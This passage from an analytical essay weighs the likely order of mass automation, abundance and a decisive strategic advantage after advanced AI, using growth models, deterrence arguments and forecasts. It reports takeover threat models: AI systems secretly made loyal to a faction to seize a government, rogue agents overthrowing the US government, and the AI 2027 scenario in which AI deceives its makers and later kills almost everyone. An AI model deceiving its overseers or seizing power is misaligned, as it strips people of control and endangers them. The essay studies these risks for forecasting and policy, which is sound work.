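Power stations also need permits, which can take much longer to get than the stations take to build. Cape Wind, a proposed wind farm off Massachusetts, spent 14 years fighting more than two dozen lawsuits, according to *The Permitting Trap* in American Affairs. It won in court, but the delays ruined its finances and its developers never built it. *The Law of Energy Abundance* (Klass and Appel, 2025) describes how American electricity supply is already struggling to keep up with new data centres and factories in many regions. Doubling that supply in four years would take a very different approach to permits.

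Binder accepts that regulation would slow the build-out but doubts that regulation could stop it. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, builders would move to another, and that a country that refused them would fall behind a country that allowed them. He considers a delay of a few years trivial, because nobody knows whether AI able to do all cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

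This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an industrial explosion will never happen, but it is less useful for working out the order of events. A five-year delay could double the time between mass automation and abundance. Moving to a more permissive place would also mean building roads, ports and power lines there first.

### Raw materials and chips

Mining is only about 1% of American output, so it could become much more expensive without greatly slowing growth. Copper is one of the more worrying metals. Mined ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large, copper mines would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. Manufacturers could instead use aluminium, which is plentiful, for most wiring.

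Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large could use up most of what remains. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one year to double.

Chips might also run short. A reader of Binder's first article argued that chip production is so complex and slow to expand that it could become the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but acknowledged that he hadn't studied them in detail. His figures also assume that AI needs roughly as much computing power as a human brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude, so this is one of the less certain inputs. He thinks if AI needed a thousand times as much, growth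 could be much slower for a while.

### Who would buy it all?

Another reader asked why anyone would make so much if people didn't want it: "who is buying a car every other day?" Others answered that factories could serve an arms race or some enormous ideological project. Demand matters more for how large the economy would eventually become than for when abundance arrives. If growth slowed because everyone had a good home, good medical care and all the cars they wanted, abundance would already be here.

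But if most people had lost their wages and received nothing in return, factories could stop making consumer goods long before everyone had enough.

Consumption would slow growth, but growth would still be explosive. Binder calculates that if an economy had the right mix of industries and reinvested half its output, both the economy and the supply of goods to consumers would double every 20 months.

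### Is a possible growth rate a likely one?

Binder's calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, to the Effective Altruism Forum made this point in a comment. Binder assumes a planner who knows what every industry needs and never builds the wrong factory, whereas real investors go bankrupt, wait to see what their rivals do, and order too many of one machine and too few of another. Even China, one of the fastest-growing large economies in history, took about seven years to double its output when it was growing at 10% a year.

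Binder gives some reasons to think that people would invest in self-copying factories. The profits would be enormous, and a few determined investors might be enough. In a simplified version of the model, investing 13% of economic output in these factories each year doubles the size of the economy in about five years, and investing 0.1% doubles it in 12 years. So an industrial explosion would not require most of society to take part, but it would need somewhere to build and governments that allowed it.

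Demand has at times doubled production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars about every two years. But their makers could hire workers and buy materials from a much larger economy that was growing slowly. If all essential industries tried to double at once, they would compete for the same steel, electricity and engineers. Binder's model includes that competition, which is partly why the first doubling takes so long.

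### Could superintelligence find a faster way?

Some critics think these estimates are too slow. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. It treats this as roughly the fastest possible rate, based on fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks. A reader of an online copy called the paper "systematically too slow", thought it underrated superintelligence, and asked why evolution should have found the best possible design. One author conceded that it was wrong to call the figure an upper bound, but pointed out that fruit flies may lack the abilities needed to rebuild an economy, in which case the true limit would be slower.

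Another reader proposed skipping ordinary robots. AI would design insects that multiply like fruit flies and then merge into large biological robots. A thousand one-milligram insects, doubling in number every two days, would produce enough living material for ten billion 100-kilogram robots after 100 days. The arithmetic is right, but nobody knows whether such creatures are possible, and a sceptic replied that designing them would take superintelligence. The author granted some chance that the world would go straight from AI to nanotechnology or advanced biotechnology.

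In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder also looks for faster routes that need less speculation by letting the automated economy choose its production methods afresh. It can do without offices and drivers' cabs and, because robot labour is cheap, go back to methods that used more workers and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. He estimates that such an economy could double in four to eight months using only technology that people have already used, but he assumes that AI removes every regulatory delay.

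Energy would then be the main limit. Today's solar panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* describes much flimsier panels that last a year. These could produce the energy used to make them, their batteries and their power lines in about ten days, and the energy supply could double within a few weeks. Some of the technology is not yet used at large scale. Binder also thinks robots and chips might be harder to multiply than solar panels, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced factories.

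### From mass automation to abundance

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase requires about 3.3 doublings, which would take about six years if the first took four years and each later one took a year. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and the table shows how other assumptions would change the result.

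| Assumption | First doubling | Later doublings | Time to tenfold output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic illustration | 4 years | 1 year each | 6.3 years |
| People consume half of output | 4.3 years | 2.3 years, then 20 months each | 8.8 years |
| Permits slow the start | 10 years | 1 year each | 12.3 years |
| Much better technology after the start | 4 years | 1 month each | 4.2 years |

Most of the wait for abundance comes before the first doubling, so much better technology saves only about two years if it arrives after that. To bring abundance much sooner, superintelligence would have to speed up the first few years, when people are still building the machines that build machines.

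If output grew tenfold and people consumed only half of it, instead of today's four-fifths, average consumption would still be about six times what it is now, enough for abundance if widely shared. Binder thinks everyone could live like a wealthy American "within a decade or so" of full automation, and sees politics as the main obstacle. But the input-output tables describe American industry, and countries without reliable electricity would probably take longer to build up their own industry.

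These examples start when AI becomes able to do all the work, and mass automation would come later. In Binder's model, with factories running around the clock, there are about 20 million robots after four years. Each could work the hours of about four full-time employees, so together they could do the work of about 80 million people, or about half the American workforce. Mass automation in America might therefore arrive around when output first doubled, with abundance two to five years later on the first two rows of the table. AI could bring mass automation forward by taking over office work sooner, but using robots to build new factories would delay it because those robots would not be taking over existing jobs.

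The gap would be longer if machines took over most paid work well before they could do all of it, because the tasks they couldn't yet do would hold back growth. It could disappear if AI-directed workers raised output as much as Davidson and Hadshar hope, because people might then become several times richer before robots replaced them. Otherwise, machines would probably do most of the work for at least a few years before most people were much better off. An actor that needed only a year or two to turn its AI into a decisive advantage could do so in that time.

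## What would a decisive advantage require, and could rivals prevent it?

An actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage by taking control of governments and computer networks, by building weapons that its rivals can't counter, or by growing its economy until it dwarfs everyone else's. These routes require very different amounts of physical industry. Hacking requires little beyond computers, but a shield against nuclear missiles requires thousands of satellites, and economic dominance requires more factories and power stations than the rest of the world combined.

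The route therefore largely determines where the decisive advantage falls in the order.

| Route | Physical industry needed | Likely place in the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks and political power | Data centres, many of which already exist | Before mass automation and abundance |
| Military technology | Satellites, missiles, drones and the plants that make them | Probably before abundance, and either before or after mass automation |
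| Economic dominance | Most of the world's factories, robots and power stations | After mass automation, and probably after the leader produces enough for abundance |

### Seizing power from inside

People who want to seize a government usually need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the state running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. For example, a president could replace officials with AI systems that obey only the president. A few people at an AI company could also secretly make its systems loyal to them, then sell those systems to the army.

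This would require automation in the army and the ministries, but not in the rest of the economy. Most people could still have their old jobs and incomes when it happened. Christiano's November 2026 scenario, in which rogue AI agents overthrow the US government, also relies mainly on computers that already exist.

But a coup gives its leaders control of only one country. To dominate others, they would still need a large lead in weapons or output, unless they could take over foreign governments the same way. That might be easier for an AI system than for a human faction, because copies of the system could already be working for several governments.

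Kokotajlo thinks small groups often gain control of much larger ones. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he imagines a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than war. He usually assumes the company's AI systems have already taken over the company.

### Can a lead become decisive in a slow takeoff?

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI improved gradually. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For instance, he thought the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the world of 1910. He imagined a future like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, in which a lead of about four months to three years might be enough. Technology companies often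 have leads of that length.

One critic replied that the German tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied them. A better design may give little advantage without the industry to support it.

Kokotajlo also had to explain why no country had stayed 30 years ahead. Britain tried to stop its early industrial machinery from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. He replied that those spies had decades to work and a whole economy to steal from, while an AI company might need to keep its secrets for only a few years. AI could make research much faster without making theft much faster, because spies would still have to get hired and win people's trust. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

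Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. Suppose the leading project has 300 secret ideas and its closest rival discovers 100 ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rival can discover those 300 ideas in under four months. The leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

The leader's own research also speeds up, so it will make more secret discoveries. But if 90% of its new ideas come from public research, its rivals get most of the same benefit. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

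The original argument still works if one organisation does enough of the important research. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30% of it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. A software intelligence explosion could concentrate research in one company, because most new ideas would come from that company's AI researchers and nobody outside would see them. Kokotajlo still thought slow spying made a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but he wasn't sure this would outweigh the shrinking lead.

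Christiano's main objection was that a company that keeps its technology to itself gives up sales, while its competitors sell theirs and spend the income on chips and research. In a fast-growing economy, those competitors would soon outspend it. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would need a large share of the world's spending, which would make it more like a coalition of states than a company.

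Kokotajlo replied that investors had funded unprofitable AI companies for years and that a government could tax a booming economy to pay for a secret project. A company can also sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. But customers could train a competing model on the AI's answers, which would help rivals catch up.

Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this could happen faster as progress accelerated. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether a company could do the same. If a company could take control of a major government from inside, that difference would matter much less.

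### Could one country outgrow the world?

A country might not have to attack anyone to become dominant. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether the leader in AI could simply grow faster than everyone else. When all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. But in an industrial explosion, growth could become faster as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with a simple formula:

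Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the economy's starting size and Y(t) is its size after time t. The economy grows at a rate of k times its current size, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one.

Suppose the leader's economy is 60, the rest of the world's is 40, k is 0.01 and time is in years. After 1.5 years, the leader's economy reaches 60/(1 − 0.9), or 600, and the rest of the world's reaches 40/(1 − 0.6), or 100. The leader's share has risen from 60% to 86%. The formula makes the leader's economy infinite two months later, so something else would have to limit growth by then. With a k of 0.001, the leader would take 15 years to reach the same share.

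In both cases, the leader's output grows tenfold before its share reaches 86%, while everyone else's output grows 2.5-fold. A country that takes this route therefore produces enough for abundance before it dominates the world economy. Mass automation comes even earlier, because growth speeds up only once machines can replace workers. The leader's citizens might still have to wait for abundance if the leader chooses, for political reasons, to reinvest nearly everything.

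The example leaves out trade. Countries that trade benefit from one another's growth, so each country's growth depends on the size of its whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, and they had the same AI and kept trading among themselves, they would outgrow it. In the formula, with k still at 0.01, the American share would fall from 25% to less than 5% in 1.2 years.

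A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else this way. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. But Britain is weak evidence that a country can pass half, because it started from a tiny share and never came close to that level. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so a bloc is more likely than a single country to outgrow the rest of the world.

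Even a large bloc would struggle to make everything itself. The machines that make the most advanced chips come from ASML, a Dutch company, and depend on suppliers in several countries. If ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have 60% of the total, but its smaller economy would grow more slowly. In the formula, it would take 4.5 years instead of 1.5 to reach 86% of the total. A government that badly wanted to dominate might accept that, or it could reduce trade gradually.

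Davidson takes copying more seriously. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that others had already developed. AI companies also find it hard to keep their methods secret. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when given more computing power to think. According to Forethought, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. A rival could also copy a robot by buying one and taking it apart.

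Companies in the leading country would also have strong reasons to share their technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by directing production in places like Germany. German factories would then make the new robots, and German companies could use them to build more.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others copying its technology. The country would have to ban many profitable sales by its own companies. Someone who had seized power in a coup might impose such a ban. The United States and its allies might also do so to outgrow authoritarian countries, by extending their existing restrictions on chip exports.

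Members of such a bloc would have reason to worry about each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might reassure the members. A single country would face less of this risk, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader expanded into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would be far richer than any country that stayed on Earth. But nobody knows whether the leader could take more than its share, and its rivals would have a strong reason to stop it.

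Davidson thinks a single company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world, though he doesn't rule it out. The world has about $400 trillion worth of machines, buildings and other physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals caught up would have to double its capital every month to match that. If doubling took about a year, as he and Hadshar estimate, the company would need almost nine years.

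### RAND's model of economic dominance

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), models when a lead in AI would fade and when it would keep growing. It tracks the gaps between a leading economy and a follower in AI quality, AI use and the number of chips available to run AI. Copying and catch-up investment shrink these gaps in one regime, but in the other each gap widens the others until the follower can no longer catch up.

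Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The economies converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap kept growing slowly, and the leader was about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. The most important input is whether better AI speeds up further AI progress enough to widen the leader's technological lead. Sytsma let this input vary evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and any value above zero widens the lead, so about 62% of runs began with a self-reinforcing lead. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who doubts that AI will cause an intelligence explosion should therefore expect extreme dominance in far fewer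 than half of cases.

Still, 82 runs reached a hundredfold gap without any self-reinforcing AI progress. In 80 of them, the leader earned more from AI and spent some of it on chips. The extra chips let it use AI more widely, and it learned from that use how to improve its AI, which raised its income again. In the other two, the leader had plenty of chips, and wider use and better AI reinforced each other directly.

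These feedback loops are slower. In an online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI progress and 14.5 years without it. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers, so mass automation would probably come well before such a gap in either case.

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower tries to slow the leader once the leader is five times as rich. In the strongest version, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips, slows its research and makes it harder for the leader to expand. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of the runs with it. That 12% rose to about 25% if the follower acted while the gap was still small. A milder policy of limiting where the leader could sell its AI rarely helped in either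 case.

Acting early therefore matters most when AI is speeding up its own progress, but in this model even early action usually fails. The follower would also have to act before it knew which regime it was in. Sytsma's model leaves out alliances and military responses, either of which could change the result.

Sytsma stresses that a country could have a hundredfold economic lead without dominating the world. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate Russia's actions, because Russia has nuclear weapons.

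### Would nuclear weapons still deter the leader?

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive most advances in AI. A country can deter an attack as long as enough of its nuclear weapons would survive for it to strike back. To dominate such a country by force, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its weapons at once, stop its leaders from ordering retaliation, or shoot down whatever they launched.

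Submarines are especially hard to destroy because they are hard to find. Radar barely works through seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors to locate them, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets.

The attacker would also have to succeed everywhere at once. If it had an independent 95% chance of finding each of 12 submarines, it would have only a 54% chance of finding them all, and a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker couldn't rehearse the operation either, because a realistic test could look like the start of a war.

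Disabling a country's communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

The biggest exception that Winter-Levy and Lalwani discuss is a very fast takeoff. Deterrence depends on whether countries can protect their weapons faster than a rival finds new ways to attack them. If a country suddenly became much better at analysing intelligence, its rivals might not see any change and so might not know they needed to respond. But its generals would still need time to test and trust the new system.

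In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) is less confident that deterrence will last. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military equipment to about a tenth, even without better robots. The leader in AI could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

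Pimpale's cost figures don't fully support this. In one example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million. The interceptor's cost then falls to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, so the defender could still afford to build more missiles.

Pimpale also uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 31% to 51% of their money on making their products and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. To make equipment ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut the cost of parts and manufacturing a lot. That is possible, since many expensive parts are made of cheap materials, but it would be easier with the robots that he leaves out.

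If the leader needed robots and much cheaper factories, a military advantage might come after mass automation. Rivals would also see the satellites going up and have several years to respond. They could build more missiles or develop other ways to deliver a bomb.

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mostly delay a rival's decisive advantage, and that countries with strong AI of their own can use the delay best. China could probably use its own AI to develop new defences for its weapons against an American lead. Russia has many more warheads but little advanced AI, so over time its economy and forces could become obsolete. The United States or China might then wear it down with a long series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war.

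Nuclear weapons would do little to stop a takeover from inside a nuclear-armed state, because the people or AI systems that seized the state might gain control of its weapons too. Retaliation might also deter an AI system less than it deters a government. A reader of the essay pointed out that an AI could restore itself from backups after a war and might accept losing almost everything on its own side if that left it with no opponents.

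### Threatening sabotage

Rivals could also try to stop a decisive AI system before anyone finishes building it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, they would sabotage its AI projects, for example with cyberattacks. Knowing this, each state might not try.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that rivals can credibly threaten AI projects because the projects are easy to attack. The biggest data centres are too large and produce too much heat to hide underground easily, most AI companies have poor security, and only a few suppliers make the best chips. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a company could otherwise spend on building better AI.

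Several critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed by rivals, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend a lot on protection, which would slow it down and warn others of its plans.

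AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that rivals may not be able to tell how far a project has got, and so may not know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully autonomous AI research as one line states shouldn't cross. But AI may take over research too gradually for a clear line. A foreign government might struggle to tell whether Claude was leading 60% of Anthropic's research or 95%.

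Another critic, David Abecassis, warns that AI could go from autonomous research to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections the transition takes months to years. That might be long enough for a cyberattack, but governments would also have to agree that the danger was real and accept the risk of war. They might act on bad intelligence and attack too early, or wait for proof and attack too late.

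Sabotage also works better against some routes than others. A state trying to outgrow the rest of the world would need several years of visible construction, which would give its rivals many chances to interfere, but a company or faction using existing data centres to seize power at home might give foreign governments no warning.

### Theft and the gap between the United States and China

A rival could also catch up by stealing the leader's model. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, fit on ordinary storage devices, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Hendrycks and Khoja think well-resourced states could already break into most AI companies' systems.

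A rival that stole the leader's model would erase the leader's advantage in software, but only briefly if the leader's AI was improving much faster than AI does today. The rival could also use the model for its own research, but its supply of chips would limit how many copies it could run. With a fifth of the leader's chips, it could run about a fifth as many copies.

Theft could also make dominance more likely. A small group that stole the best model might use it to seize power in its own country, and a government that expected theft might hurry to use its advantage before losing it.

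For now, the gap between American and Chinese AI is fairly small. Hendrycks and Khoja report that in 2025 Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the sabotage strategy, thought the two countries were probably only months apart. In late 2026 the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American ones. The true gap may be larger, since the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models.

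If a country needs a lead worth 30 years of ordinary progress, Kokotajlo's rough rule implies that a four-month lead would be enough only if technology advanced about 90 times as fast as usual. Weapons and other physical technology would have to advance that fast, not just AI software. The leader would also have to stay four months ahead throughout, but its lead would shrink if rivals used the same public research to speed up.

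A lead in computing power may be harder to erase than a lead in model quality. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it appeared to match the best American models despite American restrictions on chip exports. But *Decisive Economic Advantage* distinguishes matching a rival's models from catching up in the number of chips or in how widely companies use AI. A country can have an equally good model and still lack the chips to run enough copies to compete.

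China may be better placed on the routes to a decisive advantage that need the most industry. It already manufactures more than any other country, and it has shown it can build infrastructure and deploy new technology on a very large scale. The United States is better placed if a few months' lead in software is enough to seize power. But if seizing power takes years of building robots and power stations, China could start behind in AI and still gain the decisive advantage.

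## What do forecasters expect, and what order do their dates imply?

Forecasters have published many dates for AI that can match or beat human experts, far fewer for mass automation, and almost none for abundance or a decisive advantage. We can infer the order of two events only when the same person or group has dated both. Combining one person's date for powerful AI with another's date for an economic boom would be unreliable, because people who expect powerful AI early usually expect its effects early too.

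*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) covers most of the sequence in one scenario, a possible path from the AI agents of 2025 to a takeover in 2030.

Many other dates come from surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports what a similar panel expected in April and May 2026.

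| Forecaster | What AI can do | Work and output | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027* scenario | Superintelligence at the end of 2027 | Robot economy in 2028 and 2029 | Takeover in 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | No date | No date |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Over 50% chance of AI beyond any human expert before 2029 | No date | People probably lose control within a couple of years, unless companies slow down |
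| Erdil, November 2026 | About 20% chance of AI beyond any human expert before 2029 | Full automation in 2040 (median) | No date |
| Alexander | 90% of knowledge-work jobs in 2031 | Most jobs automated by the late 2030s, then a sharp rise in output by the early 2040s | No date |
| Greenblatt | All AI research in about 2030 or 2031, every job around 2033 | No date | No date |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116 | No date | No date |
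| Expert panel, 2026 | Most office work by 2050, if it happens this century | No date | No date |
| Economists, 2025–26 | 14% chance of AI surpassing people at most tasks by 2030 | Growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s | No date |

### The order of events in AI 2027

In the darker of the scenario's two endings, AI systems become superintelligent at the end of 2027. Over the next two years they direct a huge build-up of robots and factories. People lose their jobs, but the economy grows so fast that governments can keep them comfortable. In 2030, when the AI systems no longer need people, they kill almost everyone.

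Mass automation comes first among the visible events, followed by something like abundance and then takeover. But the AI has deceived its makers and become indispensable to the government before the robots arrive, so people probably pass the point of no return before all three. The decisive advantage is harder to date, because the AI may have had one by early 2028 and waited, or it may have needed the robots to get one.

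In the other ending, the leading company slows down and builds AI it can control. A small committee is in charge of that AI before robots transform the economy. If the company's lead is large enough to be decisive, the strategic advantage comes before both mass automation and abundance.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending, so the order of events reflects what they thought each step would lead to. But it is one detailed path out of many. They have said that they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

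### AI that beats every expert

In November 2026, everyone who worked on the AI Futures Project's new forecast thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. The AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's findings, gave a median of February 2027. Extrapolating from the recent improvement in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating from the growing share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic gave late 2027, and extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028.

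In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. His forecast has since changed a lot, mainly because of METR's report, and could change back if METR turns out to be wrong about Anthropic.

TED-AI would be able to do all white-collar work, but the group didn't estimate when firms would hand that work over to it. The group's November forecast therefore doesn't imply an order.

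### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Later that month, Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed their forecasts on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would, before 2029, produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave about 20%. Patel, the host, had expected a debate but was surprised by how much they agreed on.

They agreed that their probabilities do not differ hugely, and that even the lower one is high enough for the world to need a serious plan. They also thought antagonising China was a mistake if making superintelligence go well will take a global treaty. They disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice.

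Kokotajlo thinks that unless companies slow down substantially, misaligned AI systems will probably be "running the show in a couple years". He was correcting Patel, who had suggested that he expected AI to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo's forecast is for when people lose control, which could be well before anyone dies.

Kokotajlo gave no date for abundance, but his forecast leaves little time for it. For most people to be consuming four times as much by the end of 2029 as they do now, their consumption would have to grow by almost 60% a year for three years, starting now. If his dates are right, people almost certainly lose control before abundance. They probably lose it before mass automation too, since most firms would have only a year or two to adopt AI good enough to replace their staff.

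Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

He gives superhuman AI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Both forecasts could describe roughly the same event, with a one-in-five chance that it comes very early, so they don't imply an 11-year gap between superhuman AI and full automation.

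### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed seem to expect that machines will be able to do every task long before they can do every occupation. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

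Both questions were about what would be feasible, so the time firms need to adopt the technology can't explain the gap between the two dates. AI Impacts defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply. Occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. Taken literally, the two questions should get about the same date.

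The gap also doesn't represent anyone's view of the order, because different researchers answered the two questions. Those asked about full automation had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. That may have led them to think about the hardest cases. Those asked about "every task" may have pictured software and overlooked physical work such as plumbing.

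*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the gap as an effect of framing. Adamczewski argues for combining the two sets of answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). Combining them makes sense if both questions were about nearly the same thing, but the combined date would still depend on how many people answered each question or how much weight each one got.

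Wording better explains the difference, but the difference may still be informative. People seem to become more cautious when they think about whole jobs instead of tasks, which fits Erdil's point that a job is more than its best-known task. But the dates are unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a narrower milestone, which requires AI to outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Including the 20% chance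 that it doesn't happen this century, the median expert would put the probability at 50% only by the late 2050s.

### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the American economy, first without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, and then assuming it was slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid case, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. Robots could help in any home or factory in the world. Economists gave the rapid case a 14% chance, and moderate or rapid progress a combined 61%.

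| Group | Annual growth, 2045–49 | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Adults in the labour force, 2050 | Share if AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

About 62% of American adults are in the labour force now. With rapid AI progress, economists expected this share to fall by seven percentage points by 2050, and AI would cause roughly half of that fall (about ten million jobs). Output would be about 2.3 times its 2025 level. Neither forecast looks much like abundance. Mass automation is still possible under these forecasts, since it need not cause mass unemployment. Economists expected a large shift towards care and service jobs, which would employ 57% of the labour force.

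Growth of 3.5% seems low for an economy that has had such capable AI for almost 20 years. The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that mass unemployment, unrest or an existential catastrophe might hold back growth if AI progressed rapidly.

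The forecasts behind these medians are also very uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist's range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7%. Taken together, the AI experts' forecasts gave at least a one-in-ten chance that growth would reach 10% a year.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they disagree about how very capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagree about when such AI will arrive. So even if everyone accepted the AI Futures Project's dates, much of the disagreement about whether growth or a decisive advantage comes first would remain.

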